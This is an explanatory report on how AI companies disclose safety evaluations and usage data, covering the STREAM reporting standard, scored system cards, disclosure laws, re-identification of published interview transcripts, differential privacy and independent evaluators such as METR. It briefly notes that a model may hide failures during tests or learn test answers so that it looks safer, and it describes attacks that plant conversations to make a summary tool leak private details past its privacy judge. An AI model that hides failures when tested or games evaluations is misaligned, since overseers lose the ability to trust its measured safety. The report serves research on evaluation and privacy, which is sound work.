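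Companies also test whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and they publish the results in a model report, also called a system card, released with the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for these reports, with 28 criteria in six groups. It draws on advice from 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society.

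| Group | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat (3) | The capability and threat the test concerns; which results would show that the capability is present or absent; an example question with an answer |
| Construction and grading (9) | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring; who wrote the answer key and how they checked it. For human grading: who the graders were, how they worked, and how far they agreed. For a judge model: which model it was, how it graded, and whether anyone compared it with people or another judge |
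| Getting the model's best performance (3) | The exact model version; the safeguards switched on during the test; the prompts, tools and other techniques the testers used |
| Results (3) | Averages or other summary scores; margins of error and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Comparison (5) | With a human baseline: who the people were, how they scored, and how the testers got their best performance. Without one: why not, and what to compare the model with instead |
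| Interpretation (5) | The overall conclusion and its link to the evidence; what would have proved it wrong, and whether the company fixed this beforehand; predictions for future models; the time allowed for review before release; any notable disagreements |

STREAM gives each criterion one point, half a point or none. To earn half a point on judge validation, a report must state whether anyone compared the judge with human experts or another judge. The full point usually also requires a measure of their agreement, such as kappa. A company that made no comparison can still earn the full point by briefly explaining why, because STREAM grades the reporting and not the test. McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can meet the standard even if its tests are highly flawed, as long as a reader could tell that they are.

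Several criteria cover ways a low score might mislead. A model with its safeguards on may refuse to answer, and so appear less capable than it would be for someone who had removed them. A strict answer key may reject correct answers given in different units. Judge models may also make a score too high by favouring answers from models of their own family. McCaslin and colleagues also want companies to set the threshold before the test. In their example, a company registers in advance that a score below 60% will count as strong evidence against expert-level skill, and that a higher score will call for more testing.

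STREAM counts only what appears in the model report, so a company gets no credit for a human baseline published elsewhere. This rule spares readers from searching several documents and guessing which details still apply. Version 1 of STREAM doesn't cover studies of how much a model helps real people, or tests in which experts try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

### How model reports scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the criteria to three reports from spring 2025. Two of the researchers usually scored each test separately, the group settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

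| Model report | Best result for any one test, criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

The totals differ because some criteria don't apply to some tests. All three reports came out before STREAM did, so the scores reflect what companies reported before it existed. The models are several generations old, and a newer report could score quite differently. Reed and colleagues chose these three because they were among the most detailed of their time, which suggests that other companies' reports would have scored lower.

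Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, so each company could have improved its report just by copying the others. Google gave margins of error for a virology test, which OpenAI and Anthropic left out, but it didn't give human scores as they did. None of the companies included an example question, fully explained how the testers got the model's best performance, or specified a concrete result that would have overturned its conclusion.

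The missing details could change what a reader concludes. On the virology test, which asks models to find problems in laboratory procedures, OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, which designed the test, required models to pick *all* the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A reader who saw only OpenAI's scores, without knowing the format, could conclude that o3 had made no progress. OpenAI had not broken any rule, because SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report.

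Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and about the same on the others, though the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. The added scores made the results evidence about expert-level knowledge as well as about progress between Gemini models.

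STREAM's questions are useful outside chemistry and biology too. OpenAI's addendum on mental health identifies the exact model versions and compares the new one with the old. It doesn't give the number of test cases, a margin of error, an example, the judge's instructions or a comparison of the judge with clinicians. The number of cases appears only in the accompanying post, as "more than 1,000". Such gaps matter most when changes are small. For example, the addendum shows the pass rate on extremism falling from 0.933 to 0.925, which could easily be chance in a test of 1,000 cases but almost certainly not in one of 100,000.

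### Should tests be public from the start?

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that safety researchers should publish their protocols, datasets, saved versions of their models and evaluation pipelines at the outset, not just after the results appear. This would go much further than a better model report.

One success is enough to show that a model can do something, but to show that it won't do something harmful, researchers have to rule out failures that may be rare, that users may deliberately provoke, and that the model may hide during a test. The 0.1% of cases that failed are then more informative than a score of 99.9%. Navaie concludes that the best evidence for a safety claim is that it has survived serious attempts to refute it, and outsiders can't make such attempts without the materials. If the materials arrive months after a company has released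 the model, they are too late to inform the decision to release it.

Navaie offers some evidence that current practice falls short. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations, one met the standard for transparency, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. Navaie rated the papers alone, and with such a small sample, the true share of alignment papers that cite an independent check could be as high as 28%. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of automated research systems, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found that 83% of 24 systems came with code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

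One good reason to keep some tests secret is that published questions end up in the text on which companies train later models. A model that has memorised the answers to a biology test looks more dangerous than it is, and its developer may become too cautious or may dismiss a real warning as memorisation. Leaks do more harm to tests of a model's behaviour, because a model that has learned the right replies looks safer than it is, but outsiders most need to read the transcripts of those tests.

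The other reason to withhold questions and answers is that some of them would help someone build a weapon. This is true of parts of biology and chemistry tests, but hardly of a test of how a chatbot replies to a user with delusions.

Navaie accepts hazardous content and commercial secrets as grounds for restriction, and proposes four levels: full release, release with redactions, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. A committee that includes an independent reviewer would have to write down who could misuse the material, how likely and serious that would be, whether redaction would help, and when to review the decision. The members would sign a public record of the restriction, and outsiders could appeal. STREAM is less demanding, and lets a company leave out a sensitive detail if it has shown the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that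 body confirms this in the report.

The procedure Navaie describes works better for hazardous content than for test questions that might leak into training data. Vetted access or a delay protects the questions only until they are published, so releasing a whole behaviour test at the outset would spoil it for later use. A company can still publish the scale, the pass mark and the number of questions before testing, because none of these reveals any answers. It can also publish one example question, which Reed and colleagues think preserves much of the benefit of a private test while showing readers what it involves.

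A company could also divide a test at random, publish one half and keep the other secret. If a later model fails 5% of the public half and 20% of the secret half, the gap shows how much easier the public questions have become. The company can release the secret half once it retires the test.

Keeping a test secret from the public doesn't stop a company from training its models to do well on it. OpenAI, for example, uses its guides to sensitive conversations both to teach its models and to track their performance. That is a natural way to improve a product, but it makes the test weaker evidence of how the model will handle conversations the guides didn't foresee. A secret test guards against this only if someone other than the developer holds it.

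### Tests published with their graders, and tests withheld

OpenAI released the materials for only some of the tests in its GPT-5 addendum. It has published SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, together with the grader's instructions, so outsiders with access to the two GPT-5 versions could repeat that test. The October version did slightly worse on it, with wrong answers rising from 49% to 52%. The largest improvements were on the new tests on mental health and emotional reliance, for which OpenAI released neither the conversations nor the graders.

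Outsiders may not be able to repeat a result even if it comes from a named public test. OpenAI used StrongReject, a published method, to measure how well its safeguards resisted attempts to get around them. But it applied the method to its own test cases and scored the replies with its own policy graders, so someone running the public version would not be measuring the same thing.

OpenAI published a sensitive test in full when it released HealthBench, which tests replies to health questions. The release included the conversations, the doctors' scoring criteria and the code for the judge model. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for testing model behaviour, with test scenarios and instructions for the judge. The academic paper *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) has a supplement containing the instructions for the simulated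 users, the features that the judge scored and the full instruction sheet for the clinicians who checked the judge.

Anthropic withheld more in its report on Claude Opus 4. It described one private test as 33 questions on biological weapons and the steps in making them. Reed and colleagues point out that readers can't tell whether the questions require simple facts or planning, or whether a vague answer would pass. Anthropic had a strong reason not to print the questions, but it could have printed one with the dangerous details blacked out, as OpenAI had done in an earlier report.

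OpenAI's reasons for withholding the mental health tests are weaker. The content is upsetting but would be little help to anyone who wants to do harm, and Transluce has published tens of thousands of transcripts on the same subject. It is fair to worry that the conversations could leak into training data, but that is a poor reason to withhold the number of cases or the judge's agreement with clinicians.

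### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies most fully to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. When such a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. The company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years.

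The Act makes it unlawful for developers to make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives readers some reason to trust the summaries. But a summary can comply without including an example question, the judge's instructions or any figure for human agreement. The Act also limits catastrophic risk to incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example through help with weapons. That definition doesn't cover OpenAI's estimates of distress.

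The EU asks for more detail, but most of it goes to the regulator. Its AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" and to document their methods and results. The code of practice of July 2025 is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security give the EU's AI Office a model report, which includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. None of the three reports from spring 2025 included even an example question. The public gets at most a summary of the model report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Navaie argues that a company could follow the code fully and still produce research that outsiders can't properly check.

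A different California law, on companion chatbots, covers users' distress. Mills Rodrigo notes that it calls for reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number measures how often a filter acted, so it would rise if a company made its filter more sensitive, even if no more users were in danger. To interpret a trend, the state would need the filter's threshold and error rates.

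## What harm could release do?

Publishing some details of safety tests could hurt people, and companies have similar reasons for withholding usage data, the most serious of which is privacy. People tell chatbots about their health, money and relationships, and even after a company removes their names, someone may work out who they are (re-identification).

### The interviews Anthropic published

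In December 2025 Anthropic released transcripts of 1,250 interviews about AI and work, which Claude had conducted with 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 creative professionals. All the participants had agreed to publication, and Anthropic had redacted some details. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Northeastern Global News (2026) that the first successful matches between transcripts and interviewees took one day.

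*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) studied the 125 scientists' interview transcripts. A language model picked out 24 that mentioned published work, and a second model searched the web for matching publications. Li checked the most confident matches by hand and accepted six. Some of the matched publications were dissertations, which have one author and so identify the interviewee. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents, so trying all 1,250 transcripts would cost at most about $625.

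Scientists are easy to re-identify because they publish descriptions of their work. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) searched all 1,250 interviews and found 43 verified matches, or 3.4%. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports 53, including cases where the evidence pointed to a small group, such as a paper's authors. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) matched 9 of 33 scientists and rejected two more of their model's guesses. None of these researchers had the participants' real names, so they couldn't confirm every match or count the people they had missed.

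To get around this, Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had answered questions on Reddit and linked to their own web pages. The best models named the right person in 47–48% of them. The rate would probably be lower for ordinary chatbot users, who have less about themselves online. More worryingly, removing names does little to protect someone whose story is distinctive. When Wen and Li masked the names in a sample of transcripts where models had identified the person, at least one model could still do so in 85.3% of cases.

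Being identified could hurt the participants. Li notes that some doubted their own technical skills, criticised colleagues, or described uses of AI that might break an employer's or a journal's rules.

Anthropic replied to Li that the participants had consented to publication and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But Claude had assured the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them, which many people would take as a promise of anonymity. Anthropic may publish de-identified responses from later interviews, depending on what participants choose during the session.

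### Attacks on summary tools

Usage studies usually release counts and short descriptions of groups rather than full text, which gives an attacker less information. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested whether private details could still leak. The researchers built a copy of Anthropic's tool from its published instructions and ran it on WildChat conversations mixed with invented medical ones. Their attacker knew a target's age, gender and at least one symptom, and wanted to learn the target's disease. The attacker planted conversations designed to be grouped with the target's and to make the tool include the target's details in its description of the group.

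With Claude models and 1,000 conversations, the attack found the disease for 39% of targets, compared with 22% for guessing from the known facts alone. A more cautious version guessed only when a description seemed to reveal the disease. With five known symptoms, it made a guess for 26 of 100 targets when the tool analysed 1,000 conversations, 8 when it analysed 10,000, and 2 when it analysed 100,000. Larger studies leak less, but they can still reveal a target's disease, since both guesses from the 100,000 conversations were right.

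The tool's privacy judge is meant to remove descriptions that reveal too much, but it flagged none of those that gave away a disease. It gave more than half of them the top score, on the grounds that age, gender and symptoms are too general to identify anyone. Tamkin and colleagues found no groups with private information in an earlier audit of 5,000 conversations, but that result is less reassuring because they relied on the same kind of judge.

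### Anthropic's threat model and the Imperial College test

A threat model is a written account of what an attacker might want, know and be able to do. Anthropic published one in August 2026 for the data it shares with outside researchers. It covers four harms:

| Harm | Anthropic's example |
|---|---|
| Linking a person to their use of Claude | A named person discussed their bankruptcy |
| Learning a sensitive fact about a person | A particular person has a serious illness |
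| Learning something about a small group | A secret shared by members of one local congregation |
| Learning an organisation's secrets | A company's unannounced product plans |

An attacker can succeed by narrowing the data down to a small group, even without identifying one person. Anthropic gives the example of a group of twenty identifiable people. Revealing that they like swimming matters little, but revealing that they want advice on ending a relationship matters a good deal.

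Anthropic assumes that the attacker has all the published data, the best available AI models, and anything a member of the public could find online. It also assumes that the attacker knows how the tool works and has instructions much like the real ones. This attacker also knows the study's questions, the products it covered, its rules for including conversations, how many it sampled, and the length of the sampling period. The protection therefore can't depend on keeping any of this secret.

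Anthropic gave an earlier version of this threat model, and the group descriptions from its pilot with outside researchers, to a team at Imperial College London. The team had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more. It did not re-identify any users or find any violation of the threat model, but it recognised one popular open-source project because a group's description had kept distinctive wording from the software. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially and make descriptions less likely to copy such wording.

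The result is good evidence that the released descriptions are hard to trace to people, though one team can't rule out every attack in two weeks. It is less informative about planted conversations, because the team worked from finished data. Anthropic considers planting impractical because it publishes the sampling period only afterwards, and the planted conversations would have to be selected in random sampling, form a large enough group and pass human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an outside researcher, or someone the researcher knows, could learn a study's design in advance.

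Random sampling is probably the strongest of these defences. In the experiment, the target's conversation was always in the data. If a real study sampled one conversation in 1,000, an attack that worked on 2% of sampled targets would succeed about once in 50,000 attempts, even if the attacker planted enough conversations for the attack to work. That hardly seems worth the effort against most people, but the attacker's odds are better against someone who has hundreds of conversations about the same illness.

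### Do published instructions help an attacker?

Anthropic already assumes in its threat model that attackers have the classifier instructions, so publishing them shouldn't weaken the protection it claims. But there is some evidence that release could help attackers. Annamalai and colleagues chose Anthropic's tool because it was the only one documented well enough to test. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not published enough about theirs. However, the team thinks those companies' tools have the same basic weakness. If so, secrecy has mainly kept friendly researchers from finding it.

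The risk also depends on the kind of answer an instruction asks for. The attack works because a model writes free text about each group, and that text can include a detail from someone's conversation. A classifier that can only answer "work" or "not work" just adds to a count, so it cannot repeat a diagnosis. The four instructions OpenAI published with its 2025 study are all for classifiers of this type.

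For questions with open-ended answers, a company can wait to publish the wording until sampling ends. The Economic Index now samples continuously, so it has to rely on large groups and careful review for protection instead. Companies should also check that the examples in an instruction are invented and not copied from a user's chat.

### Minimum group sizes

Readers can sometimes work out a result that a company has hidden because the group was too small. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations sorted by how frustrated the user was:

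| Frustration | True count | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 70 | 70% |
| Medium | 29 | 29% |
| High | 1 | Hidden |

Subtracting the published counts from the total gives the hidden count, 100 − 70 − 29 = 1. Anthropic doesn't regard this as a harm in itself, and usually it isn't one. It would be harmful if all the users worked for the same small firm and the hidden category were "looking for another job". A company can prevent the subtraction by merging "medium" and "high", but this loses some detail.

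Readers can also subtract one table from another. If one release counts 240 conversations in a region and another counts 239 in the same region excluding one town, that town had one conversation. A company therefore has to check a new table against everything it has already published.

Even a large group doesn't protect its members if they all share the same secret. If all 50 people in a group have the same illness, anyone who knows that a person is in the group learns that person's diagnosis. An attacker can also use fake accounts to bring a group up to the minimum size.

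Higher minimums hide more of the rare uses, including some that matter for safety. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 100,000 messages would contain about ten of them, too few to publish under a minimum of 15.

### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy, the method of adding noise that OpenAI uses for Signals, gives a mathematical limit on how much the results can reveal about one record. Take two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra conversation. A method *M* is differentially private if, for any set of possible results *S*,

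Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for the guarantee to fail. If δ is zero and ε is 1, including one conversation can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. If ε is 10, the limit is about 22,000 times.

For a single count, the usual noise has an average size of about 1/ε. With ε = 1, the published count is typically off by one, which is negligible for a count of 10,000 but makes a count of 2 unreliable. The privacy loss adds up over everything a company publishes about the same conversations. Under the simplest accounting, 100 tables that share a total ε of 1 get 0.01 each, which raises the typical error in each count to about 100.

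Descriptions of topics suffer more than counts. Google researchers built Urania, a differentially private version of a tool like Anthropic's, which Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, compared with a version that had no such protection. They measured the share of topics that survived:

| ε used for grouping conversations | Share of topics kept |
|---|---|
| No limit (no privacy guarantee) | 91% |
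| 10 | 72% |
| 8 | 46% |
| 4 | 27% |
| 2 | 8% |

From the weakest privacy setting to the strongest, the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300.

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Google method that loses less information. It starts from the questions that analysts want to answer, then releases an artificial table with roughly the same statistical patterns as the real data. At ε = 1, a model using this table answered 63% of a set of questions about WildChat correctly, compared with 6% using Urania's output. Accuracy was no better with less noise (59% at ε = 10), so noise probably isn't the main cause of the remaining errors. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their test may favour their method. The table also failed to capture long sequences of topics within a conversation, which researchers might need to study how a conversation turns dangerous.

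Differential privacy makes planted conversations less useful. Against Urania with ε = 25, a very weak setting, the cautious attack by Annamalai and colleagues was right 48% of the time with Claude models, down from 100%. But Urania protects one conversation at a time, so someone with many similar conversations gets less protection.

A company that adds noise should publish the amount. Otherwise outsiders can't tell whether a small gap between two groups is real.

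### Commercial secrecy

Tamkin and colleagues name competition as one reason companies hold back usage data, since rivals could use it to learn who a company's users are. A competitor could use a table showing that legal work in Brazil had doubled since the spring to decide where to send its sales team. CDT (2024), a US digital rights non-profit, adds that companies may hesitate because the data could reveal "unsavory" uses of their products.

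Companies can reasonably worry that recent, detailed figures would help competitors. But OpenAI and Anthropic already publish detailed tables of what people use their products for, so both evidently think they can reveal a lot safely. Delaying release by a few months would make the figures less useful to rivals and do little harm to research.

A competitor would probably gain little from a table of classifier errors or the wording used to separate work from leisure. An instruction for judging whether users are satisfied might be more useful, because a company could use those judgments to improve its models. OpenAI has withheld such an instruction, but hasn't given this as its reason. Embarrassment is a poor reason for secrecy, and Anthropic says in its threat model that it treats unflattering findings as research results, even if they show that many people ask Claude how to cheat on their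 partners.

### Help for people who misuse models

If a company publishes the exact instruction for a filter that blocks dangerous requests, anyone can run their own copy and reword a request until it passes. A description of how users got around a model's safeguards could teach others to do the same. Anthropic withheld such descriptions from its outside researchers, which affected less than 5% of each study, but it shared most findings about what people had tried to do.

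There is little risk in people learning how to game a classifier that a company uses only for measurement. Someone who knows how OpenAI identifies work can make their own chats count as work, but gains nothing. The risk is greater when a company uses the same classifier to count harmful conversations and to block them, because people could use its exact wording to avoid being blocked. In that case, the company can publish its policy and the classifier's error rates, keep the exact wording private, and let a trusted outsider inspect that wording.

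Li and Lermen and colleagues made a similar compromise when they published their samples, success rates and costs but withheld their exact instructions. As a result, other researchers can't repeat those attacks exactly. Withholding a filter's wording would also prevent exact repetition, so companies should do it only where the wording would really help someone cause harm.

### What users expect

Even if nobody is re-identified, people may object to a company sharing what they wrote. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States, and 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Each person then rated 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their conversations, and the average rating was 37.6 on a scale from 0 (inappropriate) to 100 (appropriate).

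Users were not detectably happier to share their data with university researchers than with an insurance company, or for research on AI's risks than for advertising. Consent, anonymisation and the removal of personal details had small effects. Collecting the data without telling users, instead of asking them first, lowered the rating by about four points. Even with all three safeguards, the estimated rating for the study's baseline scenario was 41, below the neutral score of 50.

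Companies should take this as a strong warning against using the value of research to justify publishing conversations. But Tran and colleagues asked only about sharing the conversations themselves, so their results don't directly cover releasing counts or a classifier's instructions, which contain nothing that users wrote. The scenarios also said only that the company had asked for consent, not whether users had given it, so some people may have been rating a request they would have refused. People who join a panel or donate their chats have consented, provided that they understand how easily someone could recognise them.

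### Staff time and misreading

Release also takes work. Anthropic describes its pilot as slow and "resource intensive to run". The partnerships began in February 2026, and Anthropic published the first results in August. In between, its researchers helped the outside groups phrase their questions, legal and privacy teams reviewed each study, and staff read every group description before sharing it. A smaller company might not have the resources to do this.

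Most of that effort went into running new studies on private conversations, and publishing the instructions for a finished study takes much less. The company already has the text, because it needed it to run the classifier. Validation takes more work. If labelling a conversation takes three minutes, two people would need 50 hours between them to label the same 500 WildChat conversations. That is a modest amount of work for a study that governments may use to plan training programmes.

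Companies can also reasonably fear that people will misread what they release. When Anthropic checked by hand, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit their group's description. At that rate, a study of 250,000 conversations would include about 7,500 that didn't clearly fit. A journalist could take a harsh group name such as "uncritical sycophancy" at face value and treat the group's size as a measure of how often Claude flatters people.

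Secrecy is a poor way to prevent misreading, because the headline figures are already public and are also easy to misread. Published definitions help readers avoid misunderstanding terms such as "consequential" in the study by Shao and colleagues. For group descriptions, a company can put a warning in the data file itself, where people who never open the report will see it.

### Which objections apply to which items

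| Item | Privacy | Commercial secrecy | Misuse | Users' expectations | Staff time | Misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the method | No | Slight | Slight | No | Slight | No |
| Instructions and scales for measuring | Slight | Slight | No | No | Slight | No |
| Exact instructions for a filter | No | Some | Strong | No | Slight | No |
| Validation on public conversations | No | No | No | No | Some | Slight |
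| Code | No | Some | Slight | No | Some | No |
| Counts for large groups | Slight | Some | No | Slight | Some | Some |
| Written descriptions of groups | Some | Some | Some | Some | Strong | Strong |
| One row of labels per conversation | Some | Some | Slight | Some | Some | Some |
| Full conversations | Strong | Strong | Some | Strong | Strong | Some |

The ratings for code assume that the company removes passwords and anything that reveals how its internal systems work. Safety tests need a separate judgment, because published questions can leak into training data and some contain dangerous information.

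Rows of labels are harder to judge than the other items. They contain no text, but a combination of labels can be unique. Ten questions with five possible answers each allow about 9.8 million combinations (5<sup>10</sup>), so many rows in a study of 250,000 conversations would probably match no other row. A colleague who had seen one of your chats could use the published instructions to label it and perhaps find its row. The labels alone would tell the colleague little, but the colleague could also read your answers to a survey about your pay and job prospects if the row included them, as a full check of Anthropic's June 2026 findings would require.

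## Can supervised access replace release?

Under supervised access, outsiders study a company's records or models on the company's terms, and the company doesn't publish the data. This avoids most of the privacy risk of releasing conversations. But in the main programmes for usage data, outside researchers can't read the conversations, so they can ask their own questions but can't check the answers against the text. Safety evaluators who work inside companies see much more, but the companies can stop them from publishing some of it.

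### Anthropic's pilot

In February 2026 Anthropic began working with METR and two university groups, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab and Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab. Anthropic chose groups it already knew, which had expertise it lacked and which it trusted to cope with a pilot's problems. This was a sensible way to start, but it doesn't show how the company would treat an outspoken critic who applied.

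Each group wrote a research proposal and a set of facets. Anthropic's staff helped with the wording, then ran the facets on WildChat, whose public conversations the researchers could compare with the results. The groups could then revise their questions once more. After a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran the final version on about 250,000 private conversations per group, all from April and May 2026.

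Stanford and Oxford studied chats on Claude.ai. METR studied sessions in Claude Code from users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Its sample covered the days before and after a new model's release so that it could compare the two periods. All the conversations came from consumer accounts, so the pilot couldn't answer questions about companies on business plans.

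No outside researcher saw any conversations. According to Shao and colleagues, Stanford received 891 clusters, each with its size, a written description and a breakdown by every other facet. Anthropic later published the exact outputs the three groups had received. The groups' main advantages over the public were therefore choosing the questions and seeing the answers first.

The agreements let Anthropic review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. Otherwise the groups could publish what they liked, even if it was inconvenient for Anthropic. Accuracy is the ground a company could most easily interpret too broadly. Anthropic reports that it asked the groups to correct some of their descriptions of its tool. Publishing those requests would let readers check that they were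 limited to such corrections.

Staff also read every cluster description before sharing it, and redacted or removed some:

| Group | Share of clusters affected | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The percentages cover only facets with open-ended answers, and Oxford's exclude the facet that Anthropic withheld entirely because its wording was suspect. Anthropic gave a reason for each change. The shares are small, but Anthropic withheld the descriptions of how users got around its safeguards, so someone studying that subject would have lost much of the useful material.

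The Stanford paper describes this step differently. Shao and colleagues write that Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations because they "did not comply with" its usage policies. Anthropic left most of the misuse in the data, but someone who read only that paper might conclude that none remained.

The Stanford study also found that people reworked Claude's output more often than they used it unchanged. The friction it recorded often helped people clarify what they wanted.

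Oxford and METR had not finished their write-ups by early December 2026, but Anthropic's post on the pilot gives early results for both. Oxford found that users were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back more when it refused or disagreed. Oxford also found that the patterns of absorption, frustration and enjoyment resembled those in a separate study of everyday web browsing. METR's early results are about how much time coding agents save.

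The pilot was slow partly because of the privacy checks. Anthropic's own researchers repeatedly rerun and refine their questions over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't do this on Claude conversations because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review before they could see it. They had one full run, then about 60 days to analyse the output.

### Which errors the partners could detect

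On WildChat, the partners could catch ambiguous questions and overlapping categories by reading the conversations, although Stanford hand-checked only ten per facet. On the Claude data, they could catch errors that show up in the totals, such as a category that contains nearly every conversation, but couldn't tell whether Claude had put any particular conversation in the right category.

Anthropic's staff don't read the conversations in these studies either. They noticed the problem with Oxford's facet because the cluster descriptions looked misleading. A question that produced wrong but plausible descriptions would probably have passed the same review.

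Oxford's finding about warmth is vulnerable to this kind of error. Claude judged both its own behaviour and the user's mood from the same conversation. If it tends to judge both sides of a friendly exchange as warm, the two measures will rise together even if Claude's tone has no effect on how people feel. The researchers could test this on WildChat by showing the classifier only the user's messages when it judges mood, and only the chatbot's replies when it judges warmth. If the link became much weaker, the original method probably produced part of it.

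The form of the data also limited the analysis. The Stanford researchers could compare any two facets but couldn't hold a third constant. For example, Shao and colleagues found that people used Claude's output unchanged in 21% of conversations about the least serious tasks and 13% of those about the most serious. This may mean that people take more care when more is at stake, or just that serious tasks come from different fields.

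Suppose people use the output unchanged in 25% of coding conversations and 10% of legal ones, however serious the task. If coding makes up 73% of the least serious group and 20% of the most serious, and legal work makes up the rest, people will use the output unchanged in 21% of the least serious conversations and 13% of the most serious, even though nobody takes more care over serious work. To rule out this explanation, Stanford would need a table that combines field, seriousness and use of the output. Anthropic could produce one without showing anyone a conversation.

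Checking the labels is harder, but Anthropic has done it before. Handa and colleagues validated their classifier on 150 conversations that users had sent in as feedback. Anthropic could run its partners' facets on a larger set of such conversations, have people label them too, and publish how often the human and model labels match. Conversations that prompt feedback aren't typical, but they come from Claude's own users, so they're a useful addition to WildChat.

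### OpenAI's exchange and clean room

OpenAI launched the Economic Research Exchange in June (OpenAI, 2026) and chose its outside researchers through an open call. It now lists 14 projects in the first group, led by economists and other researchers from universities in several countries.

In its request for proposals, OpenAI (2026) offers each project a $25,000 grant, $7,500 a month for a research assistant, and access to approved usage data under a non-disclosure agreement. It rules out sharing conversations "under any circumstances". The researchers or their assistants must do the analysis themselves, which gives them more freedom than Anthropic's partners, who had to ask the company to run each study. Someone who works directly with a dataset can spot a strange value, change the code and rerun the analysis the same afternoon.

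OpenAI keeps more control over publication. Researchers decide on the design and analysis, but they must share intermediate findings and publish through an "agreed OpenAI review path". The review covers accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The last ground is broad enough that a company could use it to make a reasonable request, such as adding a sentence explaining that the data exclude business customers, or to keep asking for changes to a result it disliked. The request for proposals sets no deadline for the review and no process for settling disagreements. These terms are preliminary, so the signed agreements may be better.

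OpenAI also favours proposals that fit its economics team's priorities. A company that selects the questions can influence what the public learns without changing any results. The list of suggested topics is wide, though, and includes who is *not* benefiting from AI, so the researchers won't necessarily avoid uncomfortable subjects.

For OpenAI's 2025 study, a vendor held the data on users' jobs in a clean room, so even OpenAI's own researchers couldn't look up an individual user's occupation. Before deleting the data, the vendor could have let an independent reviewer run the same calculations under the same limits.

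### Evaluators inside the companies

Safety evaluators have gained much deeper access than economists. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it also gave them equipment and office space. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish some material relevant to its safety work because it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Evaluators can see this material and publish their reasoned conclusions.

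Anthropic previously had the right to veto METR's reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under those terms when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could also redact any part of their review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

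METR had also publicly criticised Anthropic in May, when it judged that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk from automated research was low (METR, 2026). *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response. So an evaluator can disagree with the company that gives it access, even when that company could block publication.

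Under the October terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can redact non-public information. METR can disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was removed. The first reports appeared in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. It includes a table of the important evidence they could and couldn't discuss.

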